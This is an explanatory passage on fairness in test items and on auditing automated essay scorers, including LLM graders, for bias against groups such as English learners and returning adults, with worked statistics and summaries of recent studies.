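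Reviewers therefore have to find the cause, which is difficult. At ACT, a diverse panel of content experts examines the flagged items, and Lin and Steedle report that the panel practically never finds a reason for bias. Some of the flagged mathematics items contain only numbers and symbols. Lin and Steedle conclude that ACT may keep an item if its DIF is slight to moderate, its other statistics are acceptable and reviewers see nothing wrong with it.

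That policy makes sense if most flags are false alarms, as they may well be at ACT. But a panel may miss a real cause, since reviewers tend to overlook what they take for granted. A second sample would settle many of these cases at little cost. The table gives a stricter policy that a college could follow.

| What reviewers find | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant demand that an editor can remove | The item names the "distributive property" | Revise it and test it as a new item |
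| An irrelevant demand that the task cannot do without | A photograph with details too small for a laptop screen | Remove it |
| A demand that belongs to the construct | The rule for inequalities | Keep it and write down why |
| No cause, class B | An item with only numbers and symbols | Test it on a second sample and remove it if the flag returns |
| No cause, class C | The same | Remove it |

The college claims that learners can set up and solve an equation, so the distributive property item does not need to test whether they know the rule's name. An editor could change the instruction to "Multiply out the bracket, then solve for x." To test whether the original wording caused the gap, the college can give each version to a random half of a new group of leavers and adults. If adults in the middle band trail the leavers by 15 points on the old wording and by 3 on the new, the old wording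 caused most of the gap. If they trail by 15 points on both, the wording was not the cause, and reviewers should consider whether the adults have forgotten how to multiply out brackets.

If the college deletes every item on inequalities because adults do badly on them, the test will no longer cover inequalities, and some adults will pass into a course that assumes they understand the topic. Before deleting any items, the developer should check which parts of the construct would be left without any.

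It also helps to add up the effect over the whole test. The distributive property item lowers an adult's score by about 0.13 marks on average, which will rarely change a decision. Five similar items would lower it by about 0.67 marks, enough to fail some people at the cut-off. *Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, points out that items with DIF in opposite directions can cancel out over a test, while others reinforce each other. Cancellation is somewhat reassuring when everyone answers the same items, but less so in an adaptive test, where one adult may get the items that favour adults and another the items that do not.

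## Auditing automated scores of written answers

A test with only fair items can still be unfair if its scoring software treats some writers differently. To check for this, an auditor asks trained people to score the same answers and compares their scores with the software's, first for everyone and then for each group. Suppose the college adds a short essay to its placement test. Software scores the essay from 1 to 6, and applicants who get 4 or more go straight into college-level English.

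### Drawing the sample

The auditor starts with a random sample of recent essays and leaves out any that developers used to train the scorer. A scorer is usually more accurate on essays it was trained on, so including them would overstate its accuracy.

The number of essays from each group determines how small a bias the audit can detect. If human and machine scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.63. The average difference for a group then has a margin of error of 0.12 with 100 essays and 0.05 with 600. A random sample of 1,000 essays would contain only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of applicants, so the auditor should draw extra essays from small groups. Essays from these groups then get less weight in the figures for all applicants, so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

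The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports an audit of the state's reading and writing tests in which human raters scored a random tenth of the answers. The sample included about 5,900 to 12,700 answers per item from emergent bilingual students, the state's term for English learners.

The audit should also cover answers that never reach the scoring model. In Texas, the software gives a zero, with no human check, to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the passage or question, and essays written mainly in Spanish. In spring 2024 these rules gave zeros to about 15 per cent of third-grade essays. Most of these zeros are probably right, but the state's comparison of student groups leaves them out, so it could not reveal a rule that gave English learners zeros unfairly often.

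### Getting two independent human scores

Two raters then score each essay without seeing the machine's score, each other's score or any information about the writer. A rater who sees that the machine gave a 3 will tend to agree with it, so the audit will overstate the machine's accuracy.

A second human rating shows how much raters disagree among themselves. Without it, the auditor cannot tell whether a gap between the human and machine scores is the machine's error or the rater's. Double scoring is expensive, so many studies do it for only a few essays. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) had second scores for 57 of its 541 essays, too few to compare human agreement between groups. If the college can't afford two ratings for every essay, it should double-score a random sample from each group. More ratings will not reveal a bias that all the raters share.

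### Agreement and average difference

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares how far apart the human and machine scores are with how far apart they would be if somebody shuffled the machine's scores among the essays:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference after shuffling)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. QWK squares the size of each error, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

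Suppose a human rater gives ten essays scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the machine gives the same essays 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The machine differs from the rater by one point on two essays, so the average squared difference is 0.2. If the machine's scores were shuffled randomly among the essays, it would be 1.8 on average. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.2/1.8, or 0.89.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the machine is too generous or too harsh:

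SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of scores

In the example, both averages are 3, so the SMD is zero. Both figures look excellent, but the machine gave the best writer a 4 instead of a 5, so if the college offers a scholarship to anyone who scores 5, nobody will get it.

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed limits for these figures that are still widely used. QWK between human and machine should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. The SMD should be within 0.15 of zero for test takers as a whole and within 0.10 for any subgroup. These limits are conventions. The 0.70 was chosen because two sets of scores that correlate at 0.7 share about half of their variation (0.7 squared is 0.49).

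In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, ETS researchers Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) still call the limits of 0.7, 0.15 and, for groups, 0.1 widely accepted industry benchmarks. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, propose that a scorer's average error in each group should be zero or close to it.

Texas applies the looser limit of 0.15 to groups as well. In spring 2024, its engine's SMD, averaged over items of the same type, was no larger than 0.05 for any group, well below that limit. The engine scored emergent bilingual students slightly higher than human raters did, by 0.01 to 0.04. One of the eight two-point questions failed a separate check on exact agreement for these students. The group figures may make the engine look slightly better than it is, because they come from the whole random sample,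 part of which developers had used to train the final model.

The choice between a limit of 0.10 and one of 0.15 can decide whether an item passes. On one third-grade question, the engine's scores were 0.13 standard deviations above the human scores for all pupils. Boys and girls each make up half of the group, so the difference for at least one sex must be about 0.13 or more. The item passed in Texas but would fail under the 0.10 limit.

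QWK is a poor way to compare groups, because it falls when a group's scores lie close together. Suppose the average squared difference between machine and human scores is 0.4 in each of two groups, so the machine's errors are equally large in both. If shuffling the scores would raise that difference to 2 in one group and 1 in the other, their QWKs are 0.8 and 0.6.

A similar problem affects the SMD when the machine uses less of the scale than human raters do. Suppose the average human score is 3 overall and 2 for one group. A machine that halves every distance from the average gives that group 2.5, so it appears to favor the group by half a point. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling the human and machine scores so that each set has the same average and spread. The difference in this example then disappears, because the machine and the human raters placed the group in the same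 position relative to everyone else. This is the right comparison if the college will rescale the scores before using them. If applicants get the raw scores, the auditor should report the raw difference too.

### Correcting for disagreement between raters

Disagreement between human raters makes a good automated scorer look worse than it is. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes two corrections. Both estimate how well the machine matches an essay's "true score", the average the essay would get from an unlimited number of raters.

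The simpler one corrects the correlation:

corrected correlation = (correlation between machine and human) / √(correlation between two humans)

If the machine correlates with a human rater at 0.72 and two human raters correlate at 0.64, the corrected figure is 0.72/0.8, or 0.90.

A correlation can be high even when the machine's scores are too high or too closely bunched. The second correction, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), reflects both problems. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at 0.64. Then 0.64 of the variance reflects real differences between essays, and 0.36 is rater noise. If the average squared difference between the machine and a single rater is 0.49, rater noise accounts for 0.36 of it and the machine's error for 0.13. PRMSE is 1 − 0.13/0.64, or 0.80. Without the correction, the calculation would give 1 − 0.49/1, or 0.51.

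The corrected figure, PRMSE, is sometimes much worse than the usual ones. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, which would pass every common limit, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. PRMSE had no agreed minimum when they wrote, so an auditor should report it beside QWK instead of relying on it alone.

The average difference between human and machine scores needs less correction because random errors mostly cancel out over many essays, although they do not in the next step.

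### Comparing writers with the same human score

The average difference between machine and human scores for a group can be zero because the machine scores the group's weaker writers too high and its stronger writers too low. The auditor therefore sorts the essays by human score and compares groups at each level. If essays that human raters scored 4 get an average machine score of 4.0 when written by school leavers but 3.7 when written by returning adults, the machine appears to penalise the adults.

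Part of such a gap can come from the human raters. Suppose school leavers average 3.8, adults average 3.3, and two raters correlate at 0.75. Because 4s are rarer among the adults, more of their 4s come from a rater who happened to be generous. The expected true score is

group average + 0.75 × (human score − group average)

For essays rated 4, this gives an average true score of 3.95 for the leavers and about 3.83 for the adults, so even a machine that always gave the true score would score the adults about 0.12 points lower. Averaging two ratings per essay cuts this false gap to about 0.07, which is another reason to pay for the second rater.

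The auditor can also reverse the comparison and group the essays by machine score. If the machine underrates adults, their essays will have higher human scores than leavers' essays with the same machine score. Noise alone would have the opposite effect, so if a group appears underrated in both comparisons, the machine is probably biased against it.

Huang and Wilson used both kinds of check on 2018 essays by third and fourth graders in one American school district. They compared three LLMs with PEG, an older kind of engine that combines more than 800 text features with a trained model. Each LLM got the scoring guide, a description of the pupils and five scored examples. The last column shows how much of the variation English-learner status explained after controlling for the human score.

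| Scorer | QWK, English learners | QWK, other pupils | Explained by English-learner status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.6% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.6% |

PEG made larger errors overall on English learners' essays than on other pupils' essays, but the difference was not significant among pupils with the same human score. The LLMs' errors were similar in size for both groups overall but differed slightly at equal human scores. An auditor who ran only one of these comparisons would have missed the difference in either PEG or the LLMs.

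The effects are small, and the study does not show whether the LLMs were too harsh or too generous to English learners, because its measure of over- and underscoring counted a point too many the same as a point too few. An auditor should record whether each error was too high or too low, as well as its size.

### From scores to pass rates

Applicants care about the decision, so the last step is to work out how the differences affect who reaches the pass mark. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Machine scoring raises the scores of four fifths of the college's applicants by 0.05 points and lowers those of the other fifth by 0.20. The overall difference is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, so a check on all applicants together would show neither difference.

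| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average machine score | 3.55 | 3.1 |
| Pass rate with human scores | 31% | 24% |
| Pass rate with machine scores | 33% | 18% |

Human raters give the smaller group an average score 0.7 standard deviations below the pass mark of 4. If scores follow a bell curve, 24 per cent of the group would pass. The machine's scores for the group average 0.9 standard deviations below the mark, which lowers the pass rate to 18 per cent. Of 200 applicants in the group, human raters would pass about 48 and the machine about 37.

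Meeting the usual limit doesn't remove the harm. If the group lost only 0.10 points, its pass rate would still fall to 21 per cent, and one in eight of those who should have passed would fail. The effect also depends on where the pass mark is. If the group's human average were 4, right at the mark, a loss of 0.20 would cut its pass rate from 50 to 42 per cent. The auditor should do this calculation with the real pass mark and count, for each group, the essays that human raters would pass but the machine would fail.

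### Essays from eleven first languages

In a July 2026 study by Gayed, an LLM scored TOEFL essays on eight topics that were not in its training data. The study used 1,100 essays by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The model, a version of Google's open Gemma 3, reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70, which just meets the usual minimum for agreement with human ratings. It performed about equally well on every topic, and only two of its scores were two bands away from the human rating.

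Because the model's accuracy depended on whether ETS raters had placed an essay in the low, medium or high band, Gayed compared writers within each band. The model placed 85 per cent of medium essays correctly, but only 73 per cent of high ones and 58 per cent of low ones. A language group with many medium essays would therefore seem to be scored more accurately, even by a scorer that ignored which group each writer belonged to.

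The model favoured European-language writers over East Asian ones in every band, and the order of the 11 languages hardly changed between bands. Of the essays that human raters had put in the high band, the model kept 86 per cent of the German speakers' there but only 52 per cent of the Japanese speakers'. A university that used the model's scores to admit only high-band writers would reject nearly half of the Japanese speakers it would have admitted on human scores, and about one in seven of the German speakers. The model also raised 52 per cent of the European-language writers' low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34 per cent of the East Asian writers'.

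The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of them (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers wrote the most and still scored below average.

Gayed's two explanations remain, and both may be true. European writers' answers may really be nearer the top of each band, or the model's scores may depend on features that come with a first language, such as sentence structure or typical errors, in ways the scoring guide doesn't justify.

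The published band shares allow a rough test of the first explanation. If each language's human scores follow a bell curve, the number of essays in each band shows roughly where that language's writers score within the band.

| Band | European advantage in the model's scores | Advantage expected from position within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.10 |
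| High | 0.30 | about 0.19 |

Rater noise might add about 0.07 to each figure in the last column, for the reason given above. Real differences in quality could then explain most of the gap in the high band, but only about half or less in the other two. Some bias in the model therefore seems likely, though the estimate depends on the bell curve. A fresh human rating of a sample of the essays would give a better answer.

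A version of GPT-3.5 has shown part of the same pattern. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu tested it on 880 TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. It scored all four groups higher than human raters did, with the largest gap, 0.29 standard deviations, for German speakers. Some comparisons used as few as four essays, and the researchers had trained the model on the same topics and languages. But two models from different companies both favoured German speakers, so this result is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

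### Scorers differ in whom they favour

Automated scoring does not always disadvantage East Asian writers. According to The Hechinger Report, a study published in 2012 found that e-rater, ETS's older scoring engine, tended to give TOEFL writers from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did, possibly because some of them had memorised well-organised paragraphs that human raters could see were off topic. (The study is probably *Comparison of human and machine scoring of essays* by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, listed in a bibliography by TIRF (2025), a foundation for research on English teaching.) On a reading test, a scorer built on BERT, an earlier language model, also gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new scorer will favour the same groups as the old one.

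Johnson and Zhang, two researchers at ETS, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report described their unpublished draft of June 2024. Neither the human raters nor the model knew the students' ethnicity. GPT-4o scored the essays lower than the human raters did, averaging 2.8 on a six-point scale compared with their 3.7. The gap was wider for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from human raters, a difference of 1.1 points compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students.

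GPT-4o may have lowered Asian American students' scores more than average because it underscores strong writing by anyone. These students had the highest human scores of any group, and GPT-4o gave only three 6s where human raters gave 732. Their average was 0.6 points above the overall average with human raters and 0.4 above it with GPT-4o. A scorer that turned each extra human point into two thirds of a point would produce the same result without treating any ethnic group differently. Comparing GPT-4o's scores across groups for essays with the same human score would show whether it treated them differently. Johnson and Zhang gave the model no scored examples, which might have made it less harsh. Whichever explanation is right, a scorer that is 0.9 points too low on average would fail an audit even without a comparison of groups.

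Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and tested it on about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students. Even with these samples, GPT-4o gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. The researchers concluded that bias was minimal, with one sizeable gap of 0.71 standard deviations between the scores of Asian and Black students.

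The study's figures are not enough to establish whether ChatGPT's scoring is biased. The 0.71 is a gap between two groups' ChatGPT scores, and human raters also scored Asian students higher. Burleigh and colleagues compared human and machine averages for each group but treated any difference below 0.5 standard deviations as too small to matter in practice. A difference of 0.3 would pass that test, though it is three times the usual limit for a subgroup. They acknowledge that the next step is to compare students whose work is equally good.

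A German study, *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025), tested several automated scorers on answers to reading questions from the 2015 PISA survey. The most accurate scorer treated boys and girls alike, but it gave pupils who mainly spoke a foreign language at home, a lower-scoring group, slightly higher scores than they had earned. It was worse at recognising wrong answers than right ones, so groups that gave more wrong answers got more marks by mistake.

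A scorer can treat every right answer alike and every wrong answer alike, yet still raise one group's average more than another's. Suppose it accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones. A group that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly gets credit for 71 per cent (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.15), a gain of 1 percentage point. A group that answers 40 per cent correctly gets credit for 47 per cent, a gain of 7 points. Comparing group averages would reveal this problem, but comparing pupils with equal human scores would not. The remedy is a scorer that recognises wrong answers better, since adjusting for home language would take marks from pupils who had earned them.

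Family income may matter as much as language and ethnicity, which get most of the attention in these audits. Yang, Raković and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, tested nine older scoring methods on 20,626 essays by American students. The scorers were biased by economic status more often than by any of the other four traits examined. Scorers trained on answers to the same essay question were 18 to 26 per cent better at predicting human scores than scorers trained on other questions, but they were also biased by economic status more often. A college that chooses a scorer only for its accuracy could therefore get a less fair one.

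The language models in these audits were all released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may bunch their scores less or favour different groups, so the results don't show how a scorer built on a 2026 model will treat a particular applicant. None of the audits compared writers by how long they had been out of education. Before the college lets software score Denise's essay, the college needs human scores for several hundred essays by people who have been away from study as long as she has.

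## Finding why a scorer favours some writers and correcting it

The college may learn from its audit that its scorer rates returning adults' essays 0.2 points lower than school leavers' essays with the same human score. The remedy depends on the cause, which the audit does not reveal. For example, collecting more essays by adults will not help if the scorer marks down informal English, nor will rewording a prompt if the scorer learned from unfair human scores.

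| Possible cause | Test | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raters scored the training essays unfairly or unevenly | A new panel rescores a sample of them | The group's scores rise |
| The training set has too few essays from the group | Retrain the scorer with more of them | The gap shrinks as the number grows |
| The scorer treats style or length as a sign of quality | Score one answer written in two styles | The score changes |
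| The scorer reacts to who the writer is | Score one text with different personal details | The score changes |

The tests for style and personal details need no retraining and take a day or two, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Unfair human scores

A scorer trained on human scores copies any bias in them, and the audit cannot reveal it. *Machines Imitating Humans*, by Nesbitt and Quesen of WestEd, describes one way to look for such bias. Software counts features of African American English in pupils' writing, and analysts check whether essays with more of these features got lower scores.

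Lower scores for essays with dialect features would not prove that raters penalise dialect, because those essays might also have weaker arguments. A stronger test is to have an editor change only the dialect features in 100 training essays to standard English, and then have separate raters score both versions without knowing about the change. If the essays are meant to be scored on argument, and the originals average 3.1 while the edited versions average 3.4, the raters have taken off 0.3 points for dialect, and the scorer has probably learned to do the same.

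Uneven scoring can cause the same harm even when no rater is prejudiced. If the college's strictest rater happened to score most of the adults' essays, the scorer will learn to give lower scores to essays like theirs. Assigning essays to raters at random prevents this and adds no scoring time. Fixing it afterwards means rescoring the essays, which takes about 170 hours for 1,000 essays at ten minutes each.

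### Too few examples from a group

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples, so a rare kind of answer has little influence. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on California's state science test. English learners wrote about 14 per cent of the answers, and on a typical item fewer than 4 per cent of their answers earned the top score. At those rates, a training set of 2,000 answers would contain about 11 top-scoring answers by English learners. Getting all 11 wrong would raise a model's overall error rate by only about half a percentage point.

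To see how this affects scores, they trained BERT on roughly 1,400 answers to each of five items, then compared the shares of English learners and other pupils who got the top score. The gap between the two groups was larger in the model's scores than in the human scores on all five items, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The effect is small, but it affects the English learners who know the most science.

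Retraining with 20 more real top-scoring answers by English learners cut the extra gap on three of the items but barely changed it on the other two. A shortage of training examples therefore explains only part of the problem. It also does not explain the TOEFL results, where Gayed's model treated Korean and Spanish speakers differently although they had written almost equal numbers of training essays.

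### Style and length as signs of quality

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested directly whether these models mark answers down for their style. They wrote 60 answers in standard academic English, 20 each for mathematics questions, Python programming tasks and argumentative essay topics. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, trying to keep its content the same. One version had grammar and spelling errors, one was informal ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and one had phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8").

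Two open models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt included a scoring guide, the instruction "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", and another instruction not to penalize informal or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost on average.

| Version of the essay | LLaMA | Qwen |
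|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses are statistically significant. LLaMA penalised nearly every informal essay by about two points, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points.

Mathematics and programming scores barely changed. The largest loss in programming was 0.15 points. The largest in mathematics was 0.40 points, which Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing. This was the only significant result of the 12, and a result that strong would appear by chance in about one in five sets of 12 tests.

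This does not show that the models grade mathematics fairly. The original answers were all good, with human scores between 7 and 10, and the models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks. Partly correct explanations leave a grader more room for judgement, and automated scorers make most of their errors on them. A learner who has half forgotten algebra and explains it informally could still lose marks for style.

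The essay results have limits too. Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers, the rewrites and the human scores themselves, and nobody independent checked that the informal essays kept all the evidence and reasoning of the originals. Each rewrite was informal or non-native throughout, while real learners mix styles. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions better. No human raters graded the rewrites, so the study does not show whether people would have been fairer.

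A further objection is that register, the level of formality, is part of good essay writing. Raters could fairly take marks off for "u gotta" on a test of academic English, though on a history test the deduction would be construct-irrelevant. But Jadhav and colleagues told the models to ignore register, and the models still marked down informal writing. A teacher who relied on such an instruction would misinterpret the scores, whatever the test was meant to measure.

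*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of LLMs that review scientific papers, is better designed to isolate style. Its rewrites imitate first-language or second-language academic writing, follow explicit rules for preserving the content, and add no errors. A test developer could borrow this method, because any change in score must then come from style or from an accidental change in meaning.

Some LLM scorers hardly react to style. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested one that gives a score from 1 to 5 to short written answers about workplace and social situations. GPT-5 models check each answer for specific content, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a simple statistical model calculates the score from the results. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and rescored them.

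| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at about a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
| Whole answer pasted in twice | 2.82 |
| One stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |

Spelling errors had little effect on the scorer, even when people could barely read the text. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which human raters gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. Reading level had some effect on the scorer, with the simplest versions scoring 0.33 points lower than the most complex ones. This gap is a sixth of the penalty LLaMA gave informal essays, though it was measured on a scale about half as long.

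Both researchers work for the company that runs this test, and about 80 per cent of the students described their English as native or near-native. Random typing errors also look nothing like a second-language writer's grammar. The result is still good evidence that asking a model narrow questions about content works better than asking it for a grade and telling it to ignore style.

Adding length used to be the easiest way to inflate an automated score. Walsh and Ivan report that, in an earlier study, pasting an essay in twice raised the scores from an older kind of language model by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Length seems to affect LLM scores less. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the correlation between score and word count on one large set of American essays was 0.71 for human raters and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B. But on essays by English learners, the correlation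 was higher for the model (0.33) than for the human raters (0.18).

The same model scored English learners' grammar about one point lower than human raters did on a five-point scale, but their cohesion only 0.12 points lower. A college that averaged the two scores would penalise these writers mainly for their grammar, even if the scoring guide gave grammar no extra weight.

The college could run its own style test by having a teacher rewrite 50 real essays by adults in a more formal style. A second teacher should check each pair for changes in meaning, and both the machine and human raters should score the two versions. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, 50 pairs are enough to estimate the average penalty for the less formal style to within about 0.17 points. If the machine's penalty is much larger than the raters', style explains at least part of the adults' lower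 scores.

### Inferring or being told who the writer is

A model might also lower a score because it has detected the writer's demographic group from the text. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, an earlier language model, to score essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Among essays with the same human score, it gave girls 0.06 standard deviations more than boys and Black students 0.07 less than white students. English learners and poorer students each got 0.10 less, but those differences were not statistically significant.

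Kwako and Ormerod then froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict each writer's group from the internal features the model used for scoring. The predictions mostly agreed weakly with the writers' real groups, between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The exception was English-learner status in essays about distance learning, where agreement reached 0.75.

This shows that the model contained information about whether a writer was an English learner, but Kwako and Ormerod could not tell whether the model used it. English learners' essays in this collection scored 2.7 on average and other students' essays scored 3.4, so any feature that predicts the score also helps to predict the group. Kwako and Ormerod add that the human scores may themselves be biased.

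In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer each writer's gender and first language from 5,592 essays on six topics from the same collection. GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about gender for 92 per cent of essays, but it guessed first language for almost all of them and was right 82 per cent of the time on average.

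That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "native" would have been right about 92 per cent of the time. The model was clearly better than this rule only on distance learning, where it was right for 86 per cent of essays and the rule for 75 per cent. Distance learning also stood out in Kwako and Ormerod's results, and 374 of the 561 non-native writers wrote on this topic. Each of the other five topics had between 26 and 60 non-native writers, too few for firm conclusions.

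GPT-4o also scored the essays in separate sessions. Its scoring errors were about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when it had guessed the writer's first language correctly, but similar for both groups when it had guessed wrongly or not at all. Yang and colleagues see a link between recognising non-native writers and scoring them less accurately.

Style could explain the link equally well. The essays that GPT-4o correctly identified as non-native are likely to be those with the most unusual phrasing, and a scorer that penalises unusual phrasing would give those essays the wrong scores even without inferring anything about the writer. An auditor can separate the two explanations by changing a personal detail and keeping the style the same. For example, one version of an essay could say that the writer's family "moved here from Vietnam" and another that they "moved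 here from Ohio". If the two versions get the same score, but rewriting the phrasing changes it, the problem is style.

The effect of personal details in the prompt is easier to test. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of LLMs in education, Warr found that ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for identical writing when the prompt gave the student's race, family income or type of school. The order of the prompts within a conversation also affected the scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer scoring, illustrates the test with an example in which ChatGPT scored the same work under a "White" label and a "Black" label.

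Giving an AI scorer a writer's demographic details can raise the score as well as lower it. *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a conference poster from April 2026, tested how ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents with and without demographic details and a scoring guide. The details raised the scores of several groups, including transgender and LGBQ+ youth. The scoring guide lowered scores, and the two effects offset each other when the prompt contained both. Part of the demographic data was simulated, and the published abstract gives no effect sizes.

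Points gained because of a label about the writer have as little to do with the skill being assessed as points lost because of one. Even when two such effects cancel out on average, individual scores still contain errors. As a simple and free remedy, the college should remove names, schools and background details before scoring, and score each essay in a new session so that earlier essays cannot influence it. The essay itself may still contain clues to the writer's background.

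### Comparing the remedies

The other causes take more work to fix. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a college that scores a few thousand essays a year.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More real essays from the group | Months of collecting and scoring | Helps on some items |
| Synthetic essays | Days of work and LLM fees | Small gains on short answers, unconvincing on essays |
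| Separate scores for content and language | A new scoring guide and new human scores | Promising, but few tests |
| A new prompt or scoring guide | Hours | Helps on some tests and harms on others |
| One offset for everybody | About 150 human scores | Corrects general harshness but not group gaps |

Developers often try to balance the training data so that each group supplies an equal share. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, using BERT on 21 items from the California science test. For each item, they trained four models on the same number of answers but different mixes of pupils. The table shows the median results for ten items that had only about 200 answers each from English learners. The score gap is the difference between the average scores of other pupils and English learners, on a scale from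 0 to 2.

| Source of scores | Accuracy | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.49 |
| Model trained on the natural mix (about 15% English learners) | 76% | 0.47 |
| Model trained on equal shares | 76% | 0.37 |
| Model trained on other pupils only | 74% | 0.43 |
| Model trained on English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |

Training on equal shares of English learners and other pupils narrowed the score gap between them to well below the gap in the human scores. If the human scores are right, this model scored English learners too high or other pupils too low. The model trained only on English learners had the smallest gap but was by far the least accurate. A small gap doesn't prove that a scorer is fair, because one that gave nearly everyone the same mark would also have almost no gap.

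With about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, Guo and colleagues found no significant distortion from any mix. They conclude that bias is not a concern when there is enough data, but their test was too weak to support this. The 1,000-answer group had only five items, and their test for score gaps cannot reach significance with five, even if all differ in the same direction. The natural mix still seems a sensible default, with extra answers from small groups if the college can get them.

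Giving existing essays more weight is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it may achieve little. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, gave second-language writers' essays about 6.5 times the usual weight and cut the scoring gap among high-scoring essays by only 9 per cent. Training the model to hide the writer's group cut the gap by 31 per cent but lowered agreement with human raters (QWK) from 0.73 to 0.70. Training it to treat essays with equal human scores as similar, whoever wrote them, cut the gap by 40 per cent and raised QWK to 0.76.

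These measurements need repeating on better data, because about two thirds of the second-language essays came from a separate collection scored on its own scale of English proficiency. A high-scoring essay there is not necessarily as well argued as a native speaker's high-scoring essay in the other collection, so some of the apparent bias may be a difference between the two scales.

Synthetic answers can fill gaps in the training data that real ones cannot. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the science from another pupil's top-scoring answer in the phrasing of real English learners. A second model discarded results that did not look like a pupil's work. The table compares ways of adding 20 answers to the training set, with results averaged over the five items.

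| Answers added | Extra gap in top scores, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.2 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 1.3 |
| Real answers | 0.9 |
| Synthetic answers | 0.7 |

The synthetic answers did at least as well as real ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But results varied so much between training runs that the improvement was statistically clear on only some items. The method also assumes that content can be separated from language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold where expression is part of what is being assessed. The method might suit a science or algebra test but not the college's English essay.

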